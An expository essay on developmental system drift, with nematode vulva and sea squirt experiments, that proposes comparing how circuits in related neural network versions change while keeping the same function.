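# Developmental system drift and the comparison of mechanisms across neural network versions

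## Developmental system drift and its proposed counterpart in neural networks

Developmental system drift is evolutionary change in the genetic basis of a trait that related species have kept. A standard example is the vulva of nematode worms. In both *Caenorhabditis elegans* and its distant relative *Pristionchus pacificus*, this egg-laying organ grows from the same three cells on the underside of the larva. The main trigger for its development is a signalling molecule of the EGF (epidermal growth factor) type in *C. elegans*, but a group of unrelated molecules, the Wnt proteins, in *P. pacificus*. Both worms inherited the organ from a common ancestor, so the trigger has since changed in at least one of the two lines of descent.

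The biologists John True and Eric Haag coined the term "developmental system drift" in 2001 for "the process by which conserved traits diverge in their developmental genetic underpinnings" over evolutionary time. Kenneth Weiss and Stephanie Fullerton had described much the same thing a year earlier as "phenogenetic drift", and the review *Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024) treats the two names as synonyms. Drift matters because developmental biologists rely on a few model organisms, such as the fruit fly and the mouse, and tend to assume that the genes behind a trait in one of them also produce that trait in related animals. That assumption is wrong where drift has happened. Nobody yet knows how common drift is, though McColgan and DiFrisco suspect it is widespread.

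Researchers who study how neural networks work internally make a similar inference. They work out, with some effort, how one model performs a task, and then a modified copy or newer version appears that performs it equally well. They then need to know whether the old explanation still holds. The biological comparison is useful here only to the extent that it helps answer that question.

### Genes, gene networks and shared traits

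A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes some product, usually a protein. Proteins called transcription factors attach to control regions of DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes, at least some of which regulate others in this way. Signals from other cells also affect the network. One cell releases a molecule, a receptor on a second cell binds it, and a relay of proteins inside the second cell changes which genes are active. Biologists call this relay a signalling pathway. The signalling molecules EGF and Wnt each start a different one.

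A homologous trait is one that two species share because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Such traits can still change a good deal. The limbs of four-limbed animals, for example, count as one conserved body part whether they are used for running or flying. To establish homology, biologists look at a trait's position in the body and at similarities too intricate to have evolved twice. They also have to specify the level at which they claim homology. Many insects share the same segment identities from head to tail, but some species form the segments one after another and others form them all at once. McColgan and DiFrisco accept that the genes behind the segment identities have drifted, but point out that this does not mean the process of making segments has drifted, because that process is not conserved across these insects.

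### What the term leaves out

Despite the similar name, developmental system drift is different from genetic drift, the random rise and fall of gene variants in a population that happens because each generation comes from a finite number of sperm and eggs. Developmental system drift concerns the relation between genes and a trait, rather than genes alone. Random change and natural selection can both produce it, and biologists often cannot tell which was at work in a given case.

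Robustness is closely related to drift but distinct from it. A trait is robust if it stays the same when a mutation or a change in the environment disturbs whatever produces it. Robustness can be measured in a single species, whereas drift only shows when one compares lineages. Robust gene networks make drift easier because mutations can accumulate in them without visible effect, but a robust network need not drift, and a fragile one can drift through compensation. Suppose that selection changes one trait, and that the genes responsible also affect a second trait, which suffers. A further mutation that restores the second trait will then tend to spread. This compensation happens only if the second trait is not robust to the first change, since otherwise there is no harm to repair.

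Developmental system drift does not cover traits that originated independently. If two species arrived at a similar trait from separate starting points, one would expect different genes. In *Heliconius* butterflies, whether a genetic difference counts as drift depends on which trait is being compared. Two species have matching warning colours that evolved separately, so the genetic differences behind the patterns are not drift. Both species also use a gene called *optix* to make red, and the control of *optix* has diverged between them. McColgan and DiFrisco count that divergence as drift because the shared set of patterning genes is homologous, even though the patterns are not.

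The same review divides drift proper into qualitative and quantitative change. In qualitative drift, the genes involved change. In quantitative drift, the genes stay the same, but the level or timing of their activity changes. For example, the fruit fly and the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita* both use the gap genes to divide up their early embryos. The activity of these genes follows a different course in each fly but ends in nearly the same pattern. Most reports of drift describe the qualitative kind, although McColgan and DiFrisco expect most real cases to mix the two.

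The effects of a mutation can also stop at different points between DNA and trait. A mutation in a control region may leave its gene's activity unchanged, alter that activity without affecting the next gene, or disturb several genes without changing the trait. McColgan and DiFrisco count all three cases as drift, so a biologist who measures only one level can miss it.

### The parts and pedigrees of networks

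A neural network processes data through many simple connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) explains that a language model's weights start out random, and that training adjusts them in tiny steps as the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. Training usually makes these adjustments by stochastic gradient descent. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

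Most current language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some are simple, such as the "1-back" head, which attends to the token immediately before. Heads and other components combine into circuits, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe as chains of operations that detect features of the input and turn them into features of the output. The best-known example is the induction circuit. When a token recurs, this circuit finds the earlier occurrence and predicts the token that followed it. The circuit needs at least two heads, one to track previous tokens and another to use that information to find the match.

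Researchers check that a circuit does what they think it does by intervening on it. The most common intervention is ablation, in which they silence a component, often by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and measure how much performance falls. Ablation is a perturbation in the same sense as removing a gene.

The remaining terms concern where a model comes from. A training run is one training of a network from one random starting point, which a number called the seed fixes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of a run. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it begins from that model's weights. A base model and its fine-tuned descendants form a model lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives this a formal shape. The models form a tree whose root is a pretrained model, and every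 other model has exactly one parent. In simplified notation,

θ(child) = FT(θ(parent), D),

where θ stands for a model's weights, FT for fine-tuning and D for the new data. The definition comes with the assumption that no intermediate model is missing from the collection, a luxury that palaeontologists do not have and that public collections of models do not offer either. It also leaves out merged models, which combine the weights of several parents.

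A model version is a released member of a named series. Version numbers are poor evidence that one version descends from another, because a developer may train the next version from random weights.

### The proposed correspondence

The proposed counterpart of drift in networks occurs when two models descended from the same weights perform a function equally well but use different circuits to do so. The change is qualitative if different heads perform the function, and quantitative if the same heads perform it with different strengths. The table lists the pairings on which this definition is based.

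| Biology | Neural networks | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Model | Loose: a species is a varied population, a model one fixed set of weights |
| Homologous trait | Function on a stated task | Fair within a lineage; loose where the models share no ancestor |
| Gene regulatory network | Circuit | Fair: in both, parts raise or lower one another's activity |
| Descent | Inherited weights | Loose: a child model receives the working circuit itself |
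| Gene knockout | Ablation | Loose: the two usually act at different times |

The largest difference, which the row on descent does not show, is that an animal inherits genes and has to build the organ again from a single cell, while a fine-tuned model inherits a working circuit that further training alters in place. The closest equivalent to embryonic development is training from random weights, which happens only once, at the root of the tree. This gives some reason to expect circuits to persist within a lineage, since they don't have to be rebuilt. Inheritance also makes them easier to trace. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so the third head of one training run has no special relation to the third head of another, but the third head of a fine-tuned copy is a continuation of its parent's third head. The definition leaves it unclear whether separate training runs, which lack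 that continuity, can show drift at all.

Selection tends to remove animals that lose a trait they need, but fine-tuning doesn't protect an ability that the new data do not exercise, so the ability may decay. Researchers therefore have to measure the function in both models before they claim drift in a lineage. If the function has got worse, the change is a loss rather than drift.

McColgan and DiFrisco regard perturbation, such as gene knockout, as to some extent the gold standard for detecting drift. If losing the same gene has different effects in two species, the gene's role has probably changed. The same reasoning applies to ablating one attention head in two related models, but the timing differs. A typical knockout removes a gene before the embryo begins to grow, so the effect includes everything that then fails to form and how the rest of the animal compensates. Ablation is usually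 done on a trained network, which makes it more like surgery on an adult.

Ablation and knockout can lead to different conclusions about whether a component is essential. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, described an example to Quanta Magazine. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, and these neurons look essential. But when researchers intervened during training to stop such neurons from forming, which is much closer to a knockout than ablation is, performance improved.

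Redundancy complicates the test further. Trott's *How a model got its weights* (2026) describes an experiment on attention heads that seemed to help a model settle the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". Ablating these heads reduced performance but did not eliminate it, especially in larger models, where several heads did overlapping work. If ablating a head has a weak effect in one model and a strong effect in a related one, the head's role may have changed, or the first model may only have more heads that can do the same job.

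### Earlier biological comparisons

Searches in October 2026 returned no paper that applies the term "developmental system drift" to neural networks, though a paper on the same idea may exist under another name. There are many broader comparisons between neural networks and biology, and parts of the table come from several of them.

The pairing of gene networks with circuits comes from *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note by Chris Olah, a founder of the circuits approach to interpretability. Olah observes that both are graphs of excitation and inhibition and that some of the same small wiring patterns appear in each. He adds that many methods for finding such patterns assume sparse graphs, whereas the weights of a neural network are dense by default. He asks readers to take the note with a big grain of salt, and its mapping is unsettled. DNA corresponds to weights,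 but genes correspond first to neurons and later to features. One of his several comparisons with evolution concerns convergence, the appearance of the same features and circuits in many networks. Drift is the opposite case, in which the function stays the same while the parts change.

Saphra compares training to evolution. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) she argues that a structure in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and that only its history would reveal this, though she adds that gradient descent is not literally biological evolution. Bereska and Gavves (2024) adopt the same view in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* and suggest borrowing the concepts of robustness and modularity from systems biology. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) urges researchers to treat finished models as snapshots of a process. These works all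 concern change within a training run. In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) instead apply "evolution" to the field's stock of algorithms and "development" to the whole process that turns an algorithm's written description into a trained model. Training therefore corresponds to evolution in one scheme and to development in the other, so a claim about "evolution" in networks is hard to judge until its author says which meaning is intended.

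Other work has built family trees of models. *PhyloLM* (Yax et al., 2024) infers relationships between language models from their outputs, treating prompts as genes and the tokens that complete them as gene variants. Each model is then a population to sample from, which fixes the problem in the first row of the table, but the method ignores the model's internals. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces fine-tuning lineages among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It also uses the word "drifts", but for changes in the traits themselves, such as licences and supported languages. These trees can show which models descend from which, but they contain no information about whether a circuit was preserved from one model to the next.

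Two related ideas come closer to the pattern of developmental system drift. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likens structurally different circuits with the same function to degeneracy in biology, where different structures do the same job. Unlike developmental system drift, degeneracy does not require a common ancestor. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) borrows the concept of representational drift from neuroscience and defines it as lasting change in how a network represents a task while its performance stays steady. This closely resembles developmental system drift, but it happens within one network over time and concerns representations, which can change even when the same parts of the network perform the task.

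The closest work concerns when two circuits count as "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which circuits in different models might correspond: what they do, when they appear in training, where they are in the network, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. He draws on neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells across animals whose nervous systems vary in their details. Circuits can correspond in some of these respects but not others. In Pythia, an openly released family of language models, 1-back heads emerged at nearly the same point in training across seeds, after about two billion tokens, but not reliably in the same layer.

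Trott considers only the first respect strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function, and he remarks that different systems in evolutionary biology also often reach the same goal in different ways. He hopes for a "phylogeny" of models that would predict which pairs share which mechanisms, but he does not connect that hope to drift. The definition of drift for networks given above, its division into qualitative and quantitative change, and the use of matched ablations in related models to detect it are additions to this literature, and so far only the biological analogy supports them.

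## Perturbation and transplant experiments in animals

Most early evidence for drift in animals came from damaging the same part in two related species and comparing the results. The nematode vulva suits such experiments because biologists know what each cell involved normally becomes and can kill single cells in a living larva with a laser. They can also easily spot a worm without a vulva because its young hatch inside it.

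### How *C. elegans* makes a vulva

The vulva forms from skin cells on the underside of the larva. Six of these cells, named P3.p to P8.p from head to tail, could each help to build it. Shin and Reiner (2018), in *The Signaling Network Controlling C. elegans Vulval Cell Fate Patterning*, call them equipotent. Normally only P5.p, P6.p and P7.p form the organ, but if a laser destroys one of them, one of the other three can replace it.

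Before the main signal arrives, Wnt proteins keep the six precursor cells competent, or able to respond to it. Cells that lose competence fuse with the surrounding skin. The anchor cell, which is in the gonad, then releases the main signal, an EGF-type molecule called LIN-3. LIN-3 binds to receptors on the precursor cells and switches on a relay of proteins that includes Ras. P6.p lies closest to the anchor cell and receives the most LIN-3, and the resulting strong Ras activity gives it the primary (1°) fate.

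P6.p in turn makes Delta-family proteins, which bind to the Notch receptor on P5.p and P7.p. This gives both neighbours the secondary fate (2°) and keeps them from becoming primary too. The three reserve cells take the tertiary fate (3°), dividing once and fusing with the skin. The vulva therefore forms from three cells in the pattern 2°-1°-2°. P6.p produces eight descendants, which form the inner part of the organ, while P5.p and P7.p produce seven each, which form its front and back. A wrong pattern can reduce the number of offspring and may prevent mating, according to *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space* (2010).

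Perturbation experiments support each step. If a researcher kills the anchor cell, all the precursor cells take the 3° fate and no vulva forms. Mutations that weaken the EGF relay have the same effect, and geneticists call these mutants vulvaless. Mutations that make the relay overactive produce extra vulva-like bumps, and these mutants are called multivulva. In the standard laboratory strain, the activity of the *lin-3* gene also has to stay within a fourfold range for the vulva to develop normally, as Barkoulas, Vargas Velazquez and colleagues (2016) report in *Evolution of New cis-Regulatory Motifs Required for Cell-Specific Gene Expression in Caenorhabditis*.

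Wnt's role in *C. elegans* is less clear. Wang and Sommer (2011), in *Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk in Nematode Vulva Induction*, noted that biologists still disagreed about whether Wnt helps to induce the vulva as well as keeping the cells competent. Vargas-Velazquez, Besnard and Félix (2019), in *Necessity and Contingency in Developmental Genetic Screens*, described the two signals as partly intermingled, because Wnt also helps to give cells the 2° fate and LIN-3 also helps to keep them competent. So the usual summary of this case of drift, that EGF induces the vulva in *C. elegans* and Wnt induces it in *Pristionchus pacificus*, oversimplifies what happens in *C. elegans*.

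### The same pattern from Wnt signals in *P. pacificus*

*C. elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* last shared an ancestor 250 to 420 million years ago. In both species, the same three cells take the fates 2°-1°-2°. In *P. pacificus*, however, P3.p and P4.p die instead of joining the skin, and P6.p has six descendants rather than eight.

Wnt signals reach the precursor cells from two directions. The anchor cell makes one Wnt protein, MOM-2, and other gonad tissue appears to make a second, LIN-44. A third, EGL-20, comes from the tail. The table gives results that Wang and Sommer compiled, many of them from earlier studies. An induced cell is one that takes a vulval fate, so a normal worm has three.

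| What was disabled in *P. pacificus* | Animals | Normal vulva | No vulva | Mean induced cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Gonad (killed by laser) | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.0 |
| *bar-1* | 118 | 0% | 99% | 0.0 |
| *egl-20* | 50 | 100% | 0% | 3.0 |
| *mom-2* | 56 | 83% | 0% | 2.4 |
| *lin-18* | 43 | 93% | 0% | 2.7 |
| *mom-2* and *lin-18* | 62 | 2% | 39% | 1.3 |
| *mom-2*, *lin-18* and *egl-20* | 52 | 0% | 60% | 0.7 |

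The gene *bar-1* makes a β-catenin, a protein that relays Wnt signals inside the cell. Without it, *P. pacificus* fails to make a vulva because the precursor cells don't divide and remain skin, as also happens without a gonad. When *C. elegans* loses *bar-1*, the cells lose their competence and fuse early, which does not resemble the effect of losing the gonad. Comparing what happens to the cells is more informative than counting missing vulvas because it links the gene to a particular step. *P. pacificus* needs *bar-1* to respond to the gonad's signal, while *C. elegans* needs it earlier, to keep the cells able to respond.

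The lower rows of the table show how redundancy can mislead an experimenter. *lin-18* makes a receptor for Wnt signals. Wang and Sommer describe the single mutants as normal, and most are, although by their own counts 17% of the *mom-2* mutants fell outside the normal range. Disabling *mom-2* and *lin-18* together leaves almost no normal animals. In the extreme case, all 50 worms that lacked only *egl-20* were normal, so a researcher who knocked out one gene at a time would have concluded that it plays no role in vulva development. Yet disabling it in the double mutant raised the share without a vulva from 39% to 60%.

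Redundancy also complicates the comparison between the two species. Vargas-Velazquez and colleagues note that *P. pacificus* has only two β-catenin genes and lacks counterparts of the *C. elegans* genes *wrm-1* and *sys-1*. *C. elegans* worms that lack both *bar-1* and *wrm-1* also have no vulva. Part of the difference between the two *bar-1* mutants may therefore come from *C. elegans* having a backup gene, rather than from a change in what Wnt signals do.

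They also question the source of the signal. In *P. pacificus* the gonad starts to induce the vulva before the anchor cell exists, and *mom-2* seems to become active in the anchor cell too late to explain this. That leaves LIN-44, but nobody had a *P. pacificus* *lin-44* mutant to test. Vargas-Velazquez and colleagues located *lin-44* activity precisely in *C. elegans* and another worm, and found it in muscle precursors beside the developing uterus rather than in the uterus itself, so the earlier placement in *P. pacificus* needs rechecking. They accept that Wnt is the only inducer from the gonad supported by evidence in *P. pacificus*, and that nothing so far points to a role for EGF, but they ask for more work on both points.

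### A receptor that works in reverse

Wang and Sommer found that the worms differ in more than which pathway they use. The gene *lin-17* codes for a receptor of the Frizzled family. In *P. pacificus*, losing this receptor increases vulva induction, even though Frizzled receptors usually detect Wnt proteins and pass the signal on, so removing one ought to weaken the signal. Worms without working *lin-17* form vulva-like structures even after a laser has killed the gonad. In a strain whose P3.p and P4.p cells survive, 47% of *lin-17* mutants had too many induced cells, and the average number of induced cells rose to 4.4.

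They propose that LIN-17 binds EGL-20 near the tail and so keeps most of it from reaching the precursor cells. Several results fit this explanation. Removing *egl-20* along with *lin-17* eliminated the defects of *lin-17* mutants in all 49 animals they examined. Forcing worms to make EGL-20 throughout the body produced vulval tissue far from the tail in about a quarter of them, compared with none of 32 controls. Restoring LIN-17 only in the tail reduced the excess. LIN-17 also opposes EGL-20 in *C. elegans*, but at a different step, when P7.p and its descendants become oriented. The interaction may therefore predate its use in inducing the vulva.

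Wang and Sommer found another change by following up an odd mutation in *lin-17*. The mutation altered one letter and destroyed the gene's stop signal, which added 17 amino acids to the protein. Of the 54 worms with this mutation, 96% had too many induced cells. The added stretch contains a short motif of a type that binds SH3 domains, which are docking sites on many signalling proteins. When Wang and Sommer disabled the motif, most of the effect disappeared. They then looked for similar motifs in the worm's normal Wnt receptors and found three in LIN-18, while the *C. elegans* version has only one weak match.

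They tested what the motifs do by putting copies of *lin-18* into the double mutants from the table, only 2% of which form a normal vulva. An intact copy raised this to 25% in one line of worms and 45% in another. A copy without the first motif raised it to more than 64% in four of five lines, and a copy without the third raised it to more than 50% in two of three. The first and third motifs therefore inhibit the receptor. Wang and Sommer propose that an inhibitor binds to these motifs until a Wnt signal arrives, but they did not identify it, and the genome contains 38 candidate proteins.

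Both worms have *lin-17* and *lin-18*, and the two LIN-18 proteins are similar along most of their length. The change is in how the parts interact, which a list of the genes in each species would not have shown.

### *Oscheius tipulae* and the limits of a gene list

A third worm, *Oscheius tipulae*, lives in the same habitats as *C. elegans* and makes the same 2°-1°-2° pattern in two steps. The anchor cell first gives P5.p, P6.p and P7.p the 2° fate. After P6.p divides, the anchor cell gives P6.p's daughters the 1° fate. Researchers discovered the two steps by killing the anchor cell between them, which leaves three 2° cells. *C. elegans* has no stage at which all three cells have the 2° fate. Its P6.p takes the 1° fate earlier and then signals to its neighbours. There is no evidence that P6.p signals to its neighbours through Notch in *O. tipulae*.

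Around 2000, geneticists had exposed *O. tipulae* to chemicals that cause random mutations and kept the worms with faulty vulvas. Vargas-Velazquez and colleagues identified the genes responsible by sequencing the mutants' DNA. The only mutation in the collection that reduced induction was a deletion of 191 letters next to *lin-3*, which removed the control region that makes the gene active in the anchor cell. They confirmed this by editing the same region in healthy worms, where inserting a single letter was enough to weaken induction strongly. The LIN-3 signal therefore matters in *O. tipulae* as it does in *C. elegans*, and they suggest it acts in both steps.

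Surprisingly, the mutations with the opposite effect were in the genes for a semaphorin and a plexin, a signal and its receptor best known for stopping growing nerve cells when they touch. Screens for vulva mutants in *C. elegans* had never found either gene. In the worst-affected *O. tipulae* mutants, about 50% of P4.p cells and 80% of P8.p cells wrongly took the 2° fate.

To check whether the *C. elegans* screens had missed these genes, Vargas-Velazquez and colleagues disabled the plexin gene completely in *C. elegans* and examined 148 worms. None had extra induced cells. Removing a second, similar plexin gene as well made no difference, so the second gene doesn't explain the result. The species therefore differ in how they respond to losing plexin.

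In the *O. tipulae* plexin mutants, the precursor cells slide past one another instead of keeping to a single row, and they end up closer to the anchor cell. P4.p and P8.p probably receive more LIN-3 as a result, so the mutant effect does not make plexin part of the inducing signal. In *C. elegans* plexin mutants, the cells also fall out of line but do not move closer to the anchor cell. A knockout shows that normal development depends on a gene, but the researchers had to measure the distances between cells to learn how.

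Similar screens return different genes for several reasons. The first is that a screen only recovers mutants that live long enough for someone to see the vulva and, in these screens, to reproduce. Many signalling genes have other vital functions, so a mutation that destroys one of them kills the embryo. *lin-3* is such a gene, and the *O. tipulae* mutant survived only because its deletion, in a control region, spared the gene's activity elsewhere in the body. One of the first *lin-3* mutations found in *C. elegans* was in the matching region for the same reason. Whether losing a gene is lethal can also vary between species. A mutation that should destroy the Wnt receptor gene *mom-5* kills *C. elegans* embryos, while *O. tipulae* worms with a comparable mutation survive, although a second mutation in the strain may have rescued them.

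Redundancy hides other genes. The first *C. elegans* screens missed the Wnt pathway, which geneticists found later by looking for a milder defect. Screens can also miss genes by chance, and the *O. tipulae* screen stopped before it had hit every gene it could. In *C. elegans*, most vulvaless mutants with defective induction have mutations in *lin-2*, *lin-7* or *lin-10*, which help to put the LIN-3 receptor in the right place on the cell. None of these genes has turned up in screens of *O. tipulae*, *P. pacificus* or *C. briggsae*. Vargas-Velazquez and colleagues infer that losing them in those worms either is lethal or leaves the vulva intact, but the screens don't distinguish between these possibilities. Coverage also varies between species. *Genetic Control of Vulval Development in Caenorhabditis briggsae* (2012) reported 13 genes, at that time the largest set found in *C. briggsae* by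 this method. The absence of a gene from one species' list is therefore weak evidence of drift until someone disables that gene directly.

### Hidden differences among close relatives

Direct knockouts can also miss differences between species if researchers record only whether a structure forms. One of the oldest examples of drift in the vulva involves *lin-39*, one of the Hox genes, which set the identity of regions along the body. Neither *C. elegans* nor *P. pacificus* forms a vulva without *lin-39*, but McColgan and DiFrisco report that the precursor cells fuse with the skin in *C. elegans* and die in *P. pacificus*.

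Researchers usually conclude that the role of *lin-39* has changed, but the default fate of the cells may have changed instead. In a normal *C. elegans*, the neighbours of the precursor cells fuse with the skin, while in a normal *P. pacificus* most of them die. In both worms, the knockout seems to leave the precursor cells with the fate of cells outside the group, so *lin-39* may still have the same role of setting the group apart. A difference between two knockouts shows that something in the two systems has diverged, but not necessarily the gene that the researcher removed.

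Drift also occurs between much closer relatives. Marie-Anne Félix killed cells and raised the activity of genes in *C. elegans*, *C. briggsae* and *C. remanei*, whose vulvas have the same pattern of cell fates. According to McColgan and DiFrisco, the same disturbance led to different cell fates in different species. Biologists call such variation cryptic because it isn't visible in undisturbed animals.

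Some cryptic variation exists within a single species. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* (2012) reports that a marker of Ras activity in P6.p is about half as strong in the standard *C. elegans* strain as in the wild strain AB1, yet both strains induce the same number of cells. Wild strains also differ in how many of their embryos die when researchers disable important developmental genes. Paaby and Gibson warn in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* (2016) that the effect of a mutation in one strain may not be representative. Most comparisons between worm species use one strain of each, so some of the differences they report could be differences between strains. Repeating the knockout in several strains of both species would test this.

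### From 679 differences to 91

The experiments so far concern one organ and a few genes that researchers picked because they looked interesting, so they cannot show how often a gene's role changes. Verster, Ramani and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative RNAi Screens in C. elegans and C. briggsae*, tried to measure this more systematically. The two worm species separated about 20 million years ago and look almost identical, and their embryos go through nearly the same cell divisions up to the 350-cell stage. But hybrids between them die as embryos, and lowering the activity of one Wnt pathway gene, *pop-1*, switches cell fates in opposite directions in the two species.

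Verster and colleagues used RNA interference (RNAi), which lowers a gene's activity without altering the gene. The worms eat bacteria that make RNA matching the target gene, and the worms' cells then destroy that gene's messenger RNA. *C. briggsae* cannot take up this RNA from its food, so the researchers used a strain carrying the *C. elegans* gene *sid-2*, which enables uptake.

Researchers started with 1,640 genes known to have a clear RNAi effect in *C. elegans*. Of these, 1,437 had a single counterpart in *C. briggsae*, and the team built the tools to test 1,333. Two people independently scored each pair of worms, and the team repeated every experiment that showed a difference. A gene counted as different between the species if at least three of the four observations agreed. By this standard, 679 genes differed, about half of those tested.

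The team excluded most of these differences after further checks. The main problem was that RNAi worked better in the modified *C. briggsae* than in *C. elegans*, so a gene could seem more important in *C. briggsae* only because the experiment had suppressed it more thoroughly. The team tested this explanation on 111 of the 508 genes with stronger effects in *C. briggsae*, using a *C. elegans* strain that is unusually sensitive to RNAi. For 40 of them, the effect in *C. elegans* became stronger. The test did not support the explanation for the other 71, but the team excluded all 508 genes because it could not separate real differences from artefacts.

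The other group contained 204 genes with weaker effects in *C. briggsae*. (The two groups add up to more than 679, perhaps because a gene with several effects could fall into both.) Better suppression in *C. briggsae* could not explain these results, but a faulty RNAi tool could. Verster and colleagues therefore built a second tool for each gene where possible, targeting a different stretch of it, and found the same difference for 91 genes. They also measured how far RNAi had lowered the activity of eight genes. In seven, the suppression was at least as strong in *C. briggsae* as in *C. elegans*, so the difference was real. They estimate that 80 to 90% of their hits are genuine. An automated count of worm numbers and sizes confirmed 26 of the 50 hits they retested. Most of the other 24 involved subtle defects, such as abnormal movement, that this method could not easily detect.

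The 91 genes are about 7% of those tested, but this figure is not an estimate of how common drift is, because it leaves out every gene that matters more in *C. briggsae*, genes with no visible effect in *C. elegans*, and differences too small to see. The study does show that dozens of genes have changed their roles in two worms that look almost the same. Recently evolved genes of unknown function changed fastest. McColgan and DiFrisco add that the hits were more often in gene families with more redundancy, which would make sense if a spare copy frees a gene to change.

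In *The Same but Different*, a commentary on the study, Haag (2014) observes that geneticists in practice define a gene's "function" by what happens when they inactivate it or activate it wrongly. If they inactivate the gene more strongly in one species than in another, its apparent function will also differ. Researchers who ablate matching attention heads in two neural networks could make the same mistake, though none of these biologists discusses this case.

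### Exchanging control regions between tunicates

Knockouts test whether an animal needs a part, while transplants test whether a part from one species works with the parts of another. Transplants are useful when the same gene is active in the same cells of both species, because comparing gene activity alone would then suggest that nothing has changed.

In *Developmental system drift in motor ganglion patterning between distantly related tunicates*, Lowe and Stolfi (2018) carried out such a test on two kinds of sea squirt, *Ciona* and *Molgula*. Sea squirts are tunicates, the sister group of the vertebrates. The two lineages separated about 390 million years ago, but their embryos are nearly indistinguishable. In both, a small cluster of nerve cells called the motor ganglion controls the larva's swimming, and it contains the same types of neuron in the same positions. One pair of these neurons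 sends its fibres across the midline and probably corresponds to the cells that trigger the escape response in fish. The gene *Dmbx* is active in this pair in both animals.

Lowe and Stolfi joined the DNA that controls *Dmbx* in *Ciona* and in *Molgula* to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so that any cell able to use the control DNA would glow. They then put each species' DNA into embryos of the other. The *Ciona* DNA lit up the correct pair of neurons in *Molgula*, but the *Molgula* DNA did not work in those neurons in *Ciona*, even though it works in *Molgula*.

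*Molgula* neurons evidently contain whatever the *Ciona* control region needs to function, but *Ciona* neurons either lack something that the *Molgula* region needs or contain something that blocks it. McColgan and DiFrisco conclude that the proteins that act on the control region differ between the species. Either transplant alone would have been misleading, because the first suggests that the two systems are interchangeable and the second that they are incompatible.

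Lowe and Stolfi added a reporter to embryos that still had their own *Dmbx*. The glow shows that *Molgula* neurons can switch on the *Ciona* region, but not that the larva could build a working neuron if that region replaced its own. Redundancy can also make transplant results misleading. Genes often have several control regions with overlapping effects, so when one region fails in a new host, another that wasn't transplanted might have worked there. A transplant can also succeed because several host proteins can activate the region, even if the protein that activates it in the donor has changed.

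Lowe and Stolfi connect this drift to the way tunicate embryos develop. The embryos' cells divide in a fixed pattern and signal mostly to the cells they touch, so their arrangement largely determines which cell becomes what. On this view, the control regions can change more freely than they could in a larger and more variable embryo. *Divergent mechanisms regulate conserved cardiopharyngeal development and gene expression* (2014) had already described a similar case in the same two species. The cells that give rise to the heart and nearby muscles were almost identical in both, but several control regions worked poorly or not at all when transplanted.

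A comparison of two species cannot show which of them has changed. *Conservation of peripheral nervous system formation mechanisms in divergent ascidian embryos* (Coulcher, Roure and colleagues, 2020) included two more sea squirts, *Phallusia* and *Halocynthia*, and studied six genes that regulate the nerves outside the central nervous system. Except in *Molgula*, regulation was strongly conserved in transplants between species, even where the DNA sequences of the control regions no longer resembled each other. *Halocynthia* belongs to the same branch of the family tree as *Molgula* but resembles the others, so most of the change probably happened in the line leading to *Molgula*, at least for these genes.

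## Surveys of development across many species

Adding two more species to the sea squirt comparison was enough to place most of the change on one branch of the family tree. With dozens of species, researchers can also count how often each step of development has changed and see whether it tends to change in one direction. Kiontke, Barrière and colleagues did this for the nematode vulva in *Trends, Stasis, and Drift in the Evolution of Nematode Vulva Development* (2007), combining published descriptions with their own observations of 51 species of rhabditids, the group that includes *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus*.

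### Reading changes off a family tree

The team first built a tree of 65 species from the sequences of three genes that all cells need for basic tasks such as making proteins. Grouping the worms by how they build a vulva would have made the study of the vulva's evolution circular.

Next, the researchers divided vulva development into characters, each with a few possible states. The number of ovaries, for instance, is either two or one. Nobody can observe the ancestors, so biologists assign them whichever states require the fewest changes across the tree, a principle called parsimony. If one species has a single ovary while its close relatives and more distant worms all have two, the simplest history is that the ancestor had two and this species lost one. If a second one-ovary species sits on a distant branch, among relatives with two, the simplest history includes two separate losses. The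 tree therefore gives the direction of the changes and their minimum number, since a lineage that lost an ovary and regained it before splitting would show no change.

*C. elegans* is the best-studied nematode, but it is unusual in how early its P6.p cell commits to the 1° fate. In most of the other species, and in worms outside the rhabditids, P6.p's daughters still need the anchor cell to take that fate, as in *O. tipulae*. The earlier commitment seen in *C. elegans* evolved only once, within the genus *Caenorhabditis*.

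Kiontke and colleagues had enough information to trace 41 characters. Fifteen never changed within the rhabditids, including the 2°-1°-2° pattern of fates. The other 26 changed 92 times in total. If each state had evolved only once, there would have been 37 changes, so the other 55 either repeated a change that had happened elsewhere on the tree or reversed an earlier one.

The source of the first signal for the vulva changed six times. In the common ancestor, several cells of the gonad sent it. Two lineages came to rely on the anchor cell alone, and two later went back to using several cells. In two more, the vulva stopped needing the gonad. Kiontke and colleagues recorded which cells the signal came from but did not identify the molecule, so a switch from EGF to Wnt would not appear in their count. Some of the changes they counted may have needed very little genetic change. In *C. elegans*,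 *lin-3* is active first in several gonad cells and later only in the anchor cell. If the other species use the same pathway, a small shift in when the precursor cells make their receptors could change which cells appear to be the source.

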